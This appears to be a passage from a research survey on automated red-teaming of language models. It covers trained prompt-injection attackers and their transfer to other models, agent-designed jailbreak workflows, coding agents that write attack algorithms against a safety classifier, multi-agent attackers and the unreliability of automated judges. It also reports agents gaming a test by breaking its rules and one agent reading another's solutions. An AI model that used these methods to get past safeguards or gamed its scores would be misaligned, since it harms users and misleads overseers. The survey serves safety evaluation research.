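Outside testers cannot make weakened copies of a closed model, so Yin and colleagues trained their attacker on a series of different models, each harder to attack than the last. This required only black-box access to the models. An attacker that first practised on GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak target, learned to defeat it but then made almost no progress against Luna, ending with a success rate of 1.4% on test cases. A better choice of first target raised this to 87.5%. Against Terra, which is more robust, the attacker succeeded on 45.0% of cases when it also practised on Luna after the first target, compared with 1.6% when it skipped that stage.

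Their rule is that an attacker should move to a new target only if it already succeeds there occasionally, which a team can check with little compute before training. The percentages count a case as a success if any of ten prompts worked. For a single prompt, the rate against Terra was 18.3%. OpenAI used self-play to train GPT-Red, an internal attacker for similar work, but Yin and colleagues note that OpenAI has not released the details.

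### Whether the skill transfers

Yin and colleagues then used the attacker trained against Terra, without further training, on six models it had not attacked before. The table shows its success rate on 560 test cases involving simulated shopping, software and everyday tasks.

| Target | One prompt | Any of ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| A Qwen 3.6 model trained to resist injection | 49.0% | 87.1% |
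| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

Before training, the same attacker failed every time against five of these models and succeeded on 0.2% of cases against Muse Spark. The training therefore taught it something general about how models handle instructions hidden in other text. This ability transfers more broadly than DTap-Red's attacks, which were finished texts that people had selected, because the trained attacker writes new prompts for each case.

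Even a low rate of transfer is useful because an attacker needs some early successes to learn from. When Yin and colleagues trained the attacker further against Muse Spark 1.2, its success rate within ten prompts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released version 1.3, which it reported to be more resistant to prompt injection, and the attacker still succeeded on 73.9% of cases without more training. A developer testing a new version can therefore get a high success rate from the start by reusing the attacker from the previous version, and so can an outsider who has kept an attacker.

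The attackers transferred less well to different tasks against Terra, the stronger target. On a separate benchmark, attackers trained against Terra succeeded in 29.9% of cases against it, compared with 72.5% for attackers trained and tested against Luna.

### A supervising agent that redesigns the team

Training changes what an attacker writes but not how the team is organized, which people designed. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) gives that design work to a supervising agent based on GPT-5. The agent writes whole attacker workflows as programs that specify what the attacker model does, in what order, and how it uses the target's replies and the judge's scores.

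The search starts with an archive of two human-designed systems and their success rates. In each of ten generations, the supervising agent reads the archive and proposes three new workflows. Each workflow is tested on 16 sample requests, and if it crashes, the agent receives the error and corrects it. The best of the three is then tested on 50 requests and added to the archive with its score. Later generations also receive a separate record of prompts that worked or failed.

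The best workflows succeeded on more HarmBench requests than any hand-designed method in the comparison, with rates of 96% versus 60% on Llama 2 7B, 98% versus 88% on Llama 3 8B, and 100% versus 83% on Qwen3 8B. These rates probably overstate how useful the replies were. On StrongREJECT, replies from Llama 2 averaged 0.58 out of 1, compared with 0.12 for AutoDAN-Turbo, the next best method.

Yuan and colleagues then tried the same workflows, unchanged, on commercial models. The workflows succeeded on 100% of requests against GPT-5.1, 88% against GPT-5.2 and 48% against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 95.5%, 75.5% and 47.5% for X-Teaming, a team of agents designed by hand. X-Teaming did better on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 67.9% to AgenticRed's 60%. The X-Teaming figures come from another group's paper, and the comparison doesn't control for the number of queries, so the small differences mean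 little.

The number of queries per success varies greatly between workflows and between target models. A workflow designed against Llama 2 succeeded on 85% of requests across seven commercial models, using an average of 324 queries per success. One designed against Qwen3 succeeded on 70% but used only 49 queries per success, so a tester with a small budget might well prefer it. The Llama 2 workflow used 94 queries per success against GPT-5.1, 736 against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 957 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

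The supervising agent also depended heavily on the starting systems and underlying model that people gave it. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two starting systems, the search stopped improving after the second generation. The search barely improved on the archive when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as supervisor. Proposing one workflow per generation instead of three lowered the best result by only 6%.

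Yuan and colleagues describe some of the resulting strategies as emergent, but their examples are mostly techniques from published research. The designs also became similar. In the run against Llama 2, workflows used prompt templates and evolutionary operators in all ten generations. A developer who relies on one such search may therefore keep finding the same few weaknesses, though the group got more varied attacks when it measured fitness by novelty.

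### Agents that write attack algorithms

In *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026), coding agents improved the search algorithms that some white-box attacks use to bring a model closer to a chosen output. The agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, received a library of more than 30 published algorithms, their past results and a program that scored new ones on a fixed computing budget. They then wrote, tested and revised algorithms in a loop that could run without human help.

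One target was OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, the best new algorithm got past it 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best existing algorithm. Another test used a 70-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. Algorithms developed on unrelated smaller models succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning.

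Panfilov and colleagues traced where each improvement came from and found that the agents mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted their settings. New ideas were rare, and nearly all were ways to get a stalled search moving again. The researchers found no fundamentally new algorithm, but recombination was enough to beat every method in the library.

To find out how much the library mattered, Panfilov and colleagues replaced it with a single basic method and internet access. They measured results with an error score that falls as the target gets closer to the chosen output. Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 without it, while GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 and 6.03. Without the library, Opus found another published method online on its own, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the one it had. As with AgenticRed, the agents' results depended on starting from a good collection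 of human work. The researchers suspect that their set-up was partly responsible, because the agents could learn only from complete runs and could not test half-formed ideas.

The agents also took shortcuts. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began to break the rules of the test, for instance by exceeding the permitted input length. Its score on the practice problem improved greatly, but its results on new requests did not. In another run, a GPT-5.5 agent noticed that a Claude agent was using the same computers, looked at Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point. A team that automates this kind of research therefore needs test cases that the agents cannot see, and someone to check how the agents got their scores.

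### From open models to a full safeguard stack

Most of these targets were single models without monitors or account enforcement, and several were small and old. A high success rate on Llama 2 is evidence that a search method works, but it is weak evidence of how often the method would succeed against a current product.

The weakened copies that Burzyński and colleagues used and the algorithms in Claudini both require the target model's weights. Claudini's algorithms also worked on the injection-resistant model, but the researchers reran them with that model's weights rather than reusing finished attack text. A developer can do the same with its own closed models, while an outsider would have to develop attacks on an open model and hope that they transfer.

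The attack on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also only had to get past a classifier. Text that misleads a classifier may not help jailbreak the model behind it.

A full stack of safeguards probably makes the shortage of early successes worse, because an attempt has to get past every layer to count. Testers with grey-box access could avoid this by rewarding an attempt that gets past one layer even if another stops it. A developer could also train an attacker on weaker targets by switching some layers off at first and restoring them one at a time.

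Account bans limit how many queries an attacker can send, a constraint that academic tests leave out. An attack that takes several hundred queries per success is practical for an invited tester but could get an ordinary account banned. An attacker trained elsewhere could need far fewer queries. Yin and colleagues' attackers needed no more than ten prompts per case. For a deployed product, this makes transfer more of a concern than the high success rates on open models.

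Their experiments are also the closest of these to real products, because they used recent commercial models through public connections. But the hidden instructions involved simulated shopping, software and everyday tasks, while the monitors OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6 look for content about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The results therefore probably reflect the models' own resistance to injection much more than the strength of those monitors.

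## Whether coordinated attackers find more than independent ones

A developer with ten attacker agents can run them separately or let them share what they learn. Sharing uses tokens, which the developer pays for, and can make the agents more alike. It is worthwhile only if the agents find more together than they would separately with the same resources.

### The chance that at least one attacker succeeds

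Suppose *n* attackers each make one attempt to get the ending of a novel from the library assistant, and attacker *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

because the product is the probability that every attempt fails. Ten attackers that each succeed 5% of the time therefore have about a 40% chance of finding at least one bypass. But if all ten send the same message and the assistant always treats it the same way, they succeed or fail together, and their chance stays at 5%. On average, one attempt in twenty succeeds in both cases, so the attack success rate per attempt would not reveal the difference.

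Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the attackers know a trick that works half the time on one novel in ten and never on the others. Their average success rate is still 5%, but ten attempts on a novel chosen at random have only about a 10% chance of success. Another hundred attempts with the same trick would barely raise that chance, but an attacker with a different idea might succeed on the other nine novels.

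Sharing results can raise each attacker's chance of success, but it can also reduce the number of different approaches the group tries. If ten attackers copy from the same record until they have only three distinct ideas, each idea needs about a 16% chance of success for the group to do as well as ten independent attackers with a 5% chance each. Sharing failures carries less of this risk than sharing successes because it pushes agents towards untried approaches. However, an agent may then abandon a good approach that failed only because it was poorly worded.

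Groups can also overlook what one member knows. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only individual agents knew favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other Claude models 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A team of attackers could make the same mistake if they discussed a popular approach and one agent never mentioned its unusual result.

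### How alike copies of one model are

The same Anthropic report gives several examples of copies of one model making the same choice. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, and over half built one of two kinds of program. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. According to Anthropic, copies differ only in their context and the software around them, so they tend to act alike when these are the same.

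A simple remedy is to give each copy a different starting point, as the SimulaMet swarm did by assigning each of its five agents its own strategy. Chance may provide much of the variety anyway. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of writing attack messages over repeated runs, keeping the rest of the attack the same. The one from X-Teaming, the multi-agent method described earlier, used a different prepared strategy in each run. The one from Crescendo, which escalates gradually, used one fixed strategy with more randomness in the wording. Crescendo's messages reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and X-Teaming's took longer to reach a similar level. Small differences in wording can probably take a long conversation in quite different directions, even when every copy starts with the same plan.

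### Whether mixing models helps

Using different models as attackers might add more variety, but models from different companies have much in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions (1 is a perfect correlation), compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

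A group of different models may still do well when one success is enough. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Attackers need only one bypass that the judge recognises, not a majority. However, some of the 98.4% must be lucky guesses, and the group had 15 attempts at each question while the best model had one.

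### What single attackers achieved

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested independent attackers in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, published in *Nature Communications*. The attackers were four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each attacked nine widely used models, one at a time, pursuing 70 harmful requests in separate ten-turn conversations. The attackers held 2,520 conversations in total and shared no information.

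The study's success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a reply with the highest harm score. A single attack was far less likely to succeed. Even for cybercrime, the category with the most successes, only 7.89% of replies received the highest score, although this figure includes the early turns of each conversation, when the attacker was often still making small talk. Results also varied greatly among the targets, all of which are now old. At least one attacker got the highest score on 63 requests against DeepSeek-V3, 43 against GPT-4o and only two against Claude Sonnet 4.

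The attackers needed no supervision once a conversation had begun, but they needed good instructions. Hagendorff and colleagues refined the instructions through extensive pretesting and included persuasive strategies and advice on handling refusals. A brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem to work, and the attackers mostly used the strategies they were given. The attacker model also mattered. With the same instructions, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, got the highest score on only four of 900 replies.

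These results also suggest how much mixing attackers adds. DeepSeek-R1 alone got the highest score on 63 requests, Grok 3 Mini on 61, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 and Qwen3 235B on nine. Together they reached 68, so the other three attackers added five requests to DeepSeek-R1's total while using three times as many conversations as it did. If the attackers' failures had been independent, there would probably have been no requests on which all four failed, but there were two. The numbers are small, but they fit the evidence that the same things are difficult for different models. Qwen3 added little useful diversity because it often revealed its plan to the target or lost track of its role as the attacker.

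### Anthropic's swarm of 45 agents

Anthropic's report also compares agents that coordinated with agents that worked independently, though they were looking for software vulnerabilities rather than jailbreaks. Anthropic gave 45 coordinating agents the same instructions, to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and all of them could use a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was valid and new. The independent agents each searched an assigned section of the projects' core code.

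With Claude Mythos Preview as the model, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm therefore found about three times as many per token. But roughly half of its vulnerabilities were outside the core directories, in code the separate agents had not been told to search. When Anthropic counted only vulnerabilities in the core code, the two methods seemed to use a similar number of tokens per vulnerability.

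Based on the rounded figures, the swarm used about 200,000 tokens for each vulnerability it found in the core code, and the separate agents used about 310,000. The swarm might really be more efficient, especially as its total includes tokens it used outside the core code. But Anthropic reports only one run of each method with this model, and 21 finds are too few to measure a rate precisely. The model probably made more difference than coordination did, since a swarm running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities, though it may not have used the same number of tokens.

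Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, and this overlap can also help estimate how many remain unfound. The swarm missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, despite its larger budget. Its agents could look wherever they expected to find flaws most easily, while the separate agents had to search the areas Anthropic assigned them. A developer might therefore do best to use both, letting some agents follow promising leads and assigning others to areas that no agent would choose.

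The swarm's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation and coordination will eventually do better than uncoordinated searching. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agrees that the two methods performed similarly per token but expects coordination to help more in real attacks. An agent working alone can find a flaw confined to one piece of code, but when an attack has to combine several linked weaknesses, one agent's discovery may help another agent work out what to look for. A group working in parallel can also do more before the defenders respond.

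The benefits of specialising and of covering different ground may well carry over to jailbreaks. A team can divide prohibited requests or types of approach among its agents, much as Anthropic divided the code. The cost per find is less likely to carry over. A software flaw stays in the same place, and a reviewer can often confirm it by running the program, while a model may refuse a message once and comply the next time. It is also harder to judge whether a harmful reply would be useful, so a swarm looking for jailbreaks is more likely to fill its forum with false successes.

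### When teams lose their extra attempts

Many jailbreak studies compare a team with a simpler method that makes fewer attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the number of attempts matters by running X-Teaming and Crescendo on 159 HarmBench requests under two limits. The higher limit allowed 50 exchanges with the target. The lower one allowed ten, with at most three retries at each turn and no restarts. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each method succeeded.

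| Target | X-Teaming, 50 exchanges | Crescendo, 50 exchanges | X-Teaming, 10 exchanges | Crescendo, 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 74.2% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 | 56.6% | 24.1% | 31.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 89.9% | 72.3% | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6% | 61.0% | 45.3% | 57.9% |

X-Teaming did better against every target with the higher limit but against only one with the lower limit. The pattern was the same when Zhang and colleagues counted only successes that three different judges agreed on. Much of X-Teaming's apparent advantage therefore came from having more attempts. The lower limit may be unfair to X-Teaming, because restarting with a new strategy is part of its design. On the other hand, the limits applied only to exchanges with the target, so the tokens X-Teaming used for internal planning didn't count toward them.

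X-Teaming kept its lead against GPT-5, the hardest of the four targets, which suggests that more elaborate planning may be worthwhile when simple escalation rarely works. Zhang and colleagues also combined Crescendo's method of writing messages with X-Teaming's methods of revising them and deciding when to start again. With a controlled budget, the combination did better than both original methods on 19 of 21 targets. This is good evidence that separate steps for revising and redirecting an attack can help. It is not much evidence about sharing among several attackers, because only one of X-Teaming's agents talks to the target.

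### One attacker against four with the same tokens

*SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) compared one attacker with a coordinated group at the same token budget. The target was an agent in a simulated workplace group chat. In a hospital chat, for example, the agent could look up a patient's record but was told not to post five protected details, such as the patient's name and record number. The attackers posed as colleagues and tried to persuade the agent to post them.

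Farajidizaji and colleagues used a single attacker in half of the runs and a team of four in the other half. The team had a private channel for planning and an overseer agent that chose who would speak next. All the attackers and the overseer ran on the same model, GLM 5.2. The attacking side had 200,000 tokens per run, which covered the public messages, the private discussion and the overseer's choices. The researchers tried seven strategies in each of 24 scenarios, for a total of 168 runs per arrangement against each target.

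| Target | Runs with a leak, one attacker | Runs with a leak, four attackers | Average share of details leaked, one attacker | Average share of details leaked, four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% | 98.2% | 85.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 95.2% | 91.9% | 74.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.9% | 44.6% | 37.7% | 24.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

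The group did no better than the single attacker against any target, and the choice of target affected the results far more than the number of attackers did. Against gpt-oss-120b, the single attacker caused a leak in 99 runs and the group in 75, a difference that chance would not readily explain.

The attackers were after private information rather than dangerous help, but they got it by persuasion, as many jailbreakers do, so this experiment is closer to a search for jailbreaks than Anthropic's is. It may still underestimate what a good team could do. All four attackers had to follow the same strategy, so the group had little of the diversity that makes extra attackers useful. The overseer gave no tactical advice, and the models' reasoning was turned off. The budget also counted the conversation history each time a model reread it, which probably left the group with fewer messages to send.

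Each run started afresh and ended at the first leak, so no agent could learn from an earlier run. The results are therefore good evidence against adding colleagues to a single conversation, but not against sharing a record across hundreds of attempts. The single attacker was also the team leader in half the scenarios, while three of the group's four members were always ordinary colleagues. Farajidizaji and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of coordination from that of the extra identities.

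### What memory studies add

Studies of memory usually test a single attacker over many attempts. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), removing the attacker's record of earlier attack combinations lowered its success rate by 26 percentage points and raised its costs. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), on prompt injection, describes an attacker with two kinds of memory, a library of strategies and a record of its work on the current set of tests. Removing either made its attacks less successful. Selecting only the relevant strategies shortened the attacker's input by 43% with one model and 61% with another, without making the attacker less effective. A shared record may therefore be much less expensive to use if agents don't have to read all of it.

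*Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) compares methods at equal numbers of attempts. Within ten attempts per request, an attacker with memory succeeded on 46.7%, 75.3% and 33.3% of requests against three targets, compared with 23.3%, 32.7% and 26.0% for the best competing method. Limiting each method to the same number of attempts makes the comparison fairer than setting no limit, but the methods may still have used different numbers of tokens.

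In *RedCodeAgent* (2025), a single agent with memory and a choice of tools succeeded more often and more efficiently than five existing attack methods run one after another. Some tests of memory don't remove all of it. The version "without memory" in *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) skips a step that confirms a finding on further cases, but the agent that proposes new attacks still reads a log of earlier work.

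These results make it likely that learning from earlier attempts helps, but a single agent can learn from them by keeping its own notes. A team with a shared record may mainly be faster, since ten agents can make a thousand attempts in about a tenth of the time one agent would need. The team may even learn slightly less from the same number of attempts, because agents working at the same time cannot see the results of attempts that are still in progress.

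### The comparison that would settle it

A fair test would give the same model the same total number of tokens in three arrangements. With a budget of two million tokens, for example:

- One attacker uses all two million tokens and keeps its own notes.
- Ten separate attackers use 200,000 tokens each and never see one another's results.
- Ten sharing attackers use two million tokens between them, including every token they spend on reading, writing and discussing the shared record.

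Comparing the ten sharing attackers with the ten separate ones would measure the effect of sharing, and comparing them with the single attacker would show whether a team finds more than one persistent agent does. The target, requests, tools, starting strategies and judge would have to be the same throughout. The researchers would also need to count distinct, confirmed bypasses, because a shared record can raise the success rate by helping every agent repeat the same bypass.

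None of these jailbreak studies makes the full comparison. Farajidizaji and colleagues tested one attacker and a group that shared information at equal budgets, but not a group whose attackers worked separately, and they measured leaks. They note that *X-Teaming* (2025) compares its method with ActorAttack using matched token budgets and the same attacker and target models. But the two methods also plan and revise their attacks differently, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of coordination either. Hagendorff and colleagues ran only separate attackers. Riegler and colleagues did not run the SimulaMet swarm with sharing turned off.

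A convincing test would also need many repetitions. If ten separate attackers together have a 40% chance of finding a bypass in one campaign and sharing raises it to 50%, researchers would need nearly 400 campaigns in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. They could reduce that number by counting the distinct bypasses in each campaign instead of recording only whether attackers found any. They should also try more than one budget, because a shared record starts empty and may not be worth maintaining in a short campaign.

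## How success is judged and distinct bypasses are counted

A campaign's results depend on which attempts the judge counts as successes and which successes the team counts as the same bypass. Most teams use an AI model as the judge because attacker agents can produce far more replies than people have time to read.

### What a judge has to decide

A full judgement covers whether the model complied, whether the content is correct and usable, and what it adds to freely available information. Suppose an attacker agent gets the library assistant to write the detective's letter, and the letter names the gardener as the murderer. The assistant has complied, but the answer is useless if the murderer is really the doctor. Even a correct answer adds nothing if an online encyclopedia already reveals the plot.

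Even people who label replies by hand apply different standards. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), labellers counted a reply as harmful if it showed intent to comply, even if its instructions would not work. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the testing organisation FAR.AI, also required technical replies to be specific and consistent enough for an expert to check, although its labellers were not subject experts. Riegler and colleagues, who ran the SimulaMet swarm, required concrete steps that someone could carry out. The same set of replies could therefore have three different success rates.

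A definition of success must be relevant to safety as well as precise. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that a team could define a bad reply as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety. They distinguish the standard a team cares about from the judge used as a proxy for it, and argue that a success rate only estimates how often attacks meet the standard.

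### How automated judges work

The earliest automated judges searched replies for stock refusal phrases and counted any reply without them as a success. This takes almost no computation, but a reply can avoid those phrases and still contain nothing useful. StrongREJECT, the marking scheme mentioned earlier, gives a refusal zero. It rates any other reply for how specific and how convincing it is, then combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1. It does not check whether the content is true, so a fluent wrong answer may still score well. JADES, a newer judge, divides the request into weighted sub-questions and marks the reply on each.

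*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated judges on the same human-labelled replies. On 400 replies that included refusals, JADES agreed with the labels 92.3% of the time and StrongREJECT 89.5%. A second set of 330 replies was harder because it contained no outright refusals. Only 73 of those replies were successes, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, another standard collection of harmful requests, agreed with the labels on 85.5% of this set, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were real successes.

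JADES did best on both sets. Its creators built the first set, which may have favoured it, but they did not build the second. All the replies came from models that are now old. None of the six judges checks what a reply adds to public information, which developers usually consider later, when they rate a bypass's severity.

### Why most alarms can be false

A judge that is nearly always right can still be wrong about most of the successes it reports. Take 1,000 attempts on a well-protected model, of which 1% really succeed. The judge catches 95% of the real successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures. On average, it produces these results:

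| | Flagged as success | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Failures | 19.8 | 970.2 | 990 |
| All attempts | 29.3 | 970.7 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 29.3 alarms are real, so the judge's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is about a third. The team would report a success rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. If 300 of the 1,000 attempts had succeeded, the same judge would have raised 285 true alarms and 14 false ones, for a precision of 95%. A judge that works well on an easily jailbroken model can therefore mislead a team testing a more robust one.

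A team that knows both of the judge's error rates can work back to the true success rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (2.93% − 2%) ÷ (95% − 2%), or 1%. But if the judge's false alarm rate were 2.5%, the same reported rate would mean a true rate below 0.5%. When successes are rare, a small error in measuring the judge can halve or double the estimate, so it is safer to have people read everything the judge flags as a success.

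Timm and colleagues used a judge that counts a reply as a success only if it passes separate tests for compliance, for relevance to the request, and for containing enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. They checked the judge unusually carefully, comparing its verdicts with human labels on 600 attempts and re-examining every disagreement. It counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. Its error rates also varied by subject. It counted 7.6% of chemistry failures as successes, and it missed 33% of successes in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. A comparison of success rates between subjects would partly reflect these differences in the judge's accuracy.

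False alarms have little effect on the team's main result, because the team calls a jailbreak universal only if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a subject. Missed successes are a bigger problem. At the average miss rate, the judge would mark a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests as working on only about 69%, so it would not count as universal. In biology, even a jailbreak that always worked would be marked as working on only about 67%. The team found ten universal jailbreaks in biology against an earlier model, Grok 4.3, so the judge must miss fewer successes with some jailbreaks than with others. Still, the counts are more likely too low than too high.

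### How attackers come to exploit the judge

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, an attacker that fails 100 times on one request has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. A search that stops at the first alarm would therefore report success on most requests even if the model never complied.

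*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses the term "implicit judge hacking" for cases where an attacker exploits the judge's errors without trying to. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt and keeps the reply that the judge scores as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision.

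In explicit judge hacking, the attacker learns to exploit the judge's errors because the judge's score guides its search, as it does for the trained attackers and the swarm described earlier. Researchers tracked several attacks as the attackers revised their prompts and found that human ratings of harm stayed largely flat.

The study's title refers to its finding that four widely used judges did little better than chance. People labelled 6,642 replies, all of which a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out the obvious refusals that judges handle easily, which probably explains much of the difference from Mu's results. The finding applies only to flagged replies that a team would otherwise accept as harmful, not to all attempts.

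Adding more judges did not eliminate judging errors, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Collecting several flagged replies for each request, instead of stopping at the first, helped more because the flags are less likely to all be false. Another precaution is to use one judge to guide the search and a different one for the final count. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this from using a single judge for both, where the same errors can affect the result twice. People still need to check a sample if the two judges make similar mistakes.

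### What people found in the swarm's results

The SimulaMet swarm made 225 attacks each on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the results show how much a human check can change a comparison. A Claude model judged GPT-4o's replies, and GPT-4o judged Claude's. One researcher then read every reply the judge had scored as successful. The effective harm rate is the share of all attempts that produced harmful content this researcher considered usable.

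| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate according to the judge | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Effective harm rate | 45.8% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT, two graders that scored every reply | 42.7% and 44.0% | 11.6% and 4.9% |
| StrongREJECT, Anthropic grader, replies it agreed to score | 13.6% | 1.9% |

Of the replies that the judge had flagged, 103 of the 137 from GPT-4o were usable, compared with none of the 90 from Claude. Claude had reinterpreted the request as something harmless, given educational content with warnings, or identified the jailbreak and refused. GPT-4o, as the judge, often scored these refusals as successes because they were well structured and followed the requested format. A buyer that rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models, even though Claude gave no usable help in the replies checked.

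The two targets had different judges, so the judges' rates cannot show whether Claude's replies were harder to score or GPT-4o was the worse judge. Riegler and colleagues therefore had three graders apply StrongREJECT to both targets, and all three rated GPT-4o's replies as harmful more often. The Anthropic grader refused to score 51 replies, 41 of them from GPT-4o and mostly about explosives. The unscored replies may well have been among the most harmful, in which case that grader's 13.6% figure is too low.

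The main weakness is that one person made the final decisions, in a single pass and without recording them individually, so nobody can tell how often a second reader would have agreed. Riegler and colleagues describe the effective harm rates as lower bounds because nobody read the replies the judge had scored as failures, but this holds only if the reader did not mistake harmless replies for harmful ones. The zero for Claude is also less certain than it looks, because the two graders that scored everything rated 26 and 11 of its replies as harmful. Riegler and colleagues attribute this to StrongREJECT giving credit for partial compliance. The large gap between the models is well supported, but the exact rates depend on what one person counted as harmful.

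### When a bypass makes the answers worse

A usable answer may still be worse than the model could have given without the bypass. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, defined this loss as a share of the model's original accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without safeguards

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly without safeguards and 60% after a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is 25%, the share of its original accuracy that it lost. The calculation leaves out questions that the model still refuses, so the tax measures lost accuracy and not how often the jailbreak fails.

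It is hard to grade the accuracy of instructions for a weapon, so Nikolić and colleagues trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while others reduced it by up to 92%. This loss, called the jailbreak tax, could differ greatly between attacks with similar success rates. Larger models did not have a lower tax in these tests. That result alone would give developers some reason to expect jailbroken models to stay less useful as models grow.

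Results from newer models have superseded that finding. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks at Anthropic on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. The strongest attack reduced Opus's accuracy by only 2%. Many of the jailbreaks hide the request in a code, which a more capable model can decipher with less effect on the rest of its work.

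Jailbreaks reduce performance more on tasks that take more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small errors compound over many steps, but they haven't tested this. If a jailbreak lowered the chance of getting each step right from 95% to 90%, the chance of getting ten steps right in a row would fall from 60% to 35%.

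Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on the jailbreak tax, the drop in performance that a jailbreak causes, when arguing that a model is safe. This seems right for knowledge questions, although their tests covered only Claude models and harmless questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past current classifiers. The tax may still offer some protection on long agentic tasks. A team rating the severity of a bypass should measure how well the model works under that bypass, as OpenAI does with CyberGym.

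### One campaign, three success rates

Suppose three attackers each make ten attempts on each of 100 requests, and a perfect judge finds 100 successes in the 3,000 attempts. The successes fall on 20 requests for the first attacker, 15 for the second and 10 for the third. Because some of these requests are the same, at least one attacker succeeds on 30 different requests. The team could truthfully report any of these rates:

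| What the team counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Each attempt | 3.3% |
| Each request after ten attempts, averaged over the attackers | 15% |
| Each request, if any attacker succeeds | 30% |

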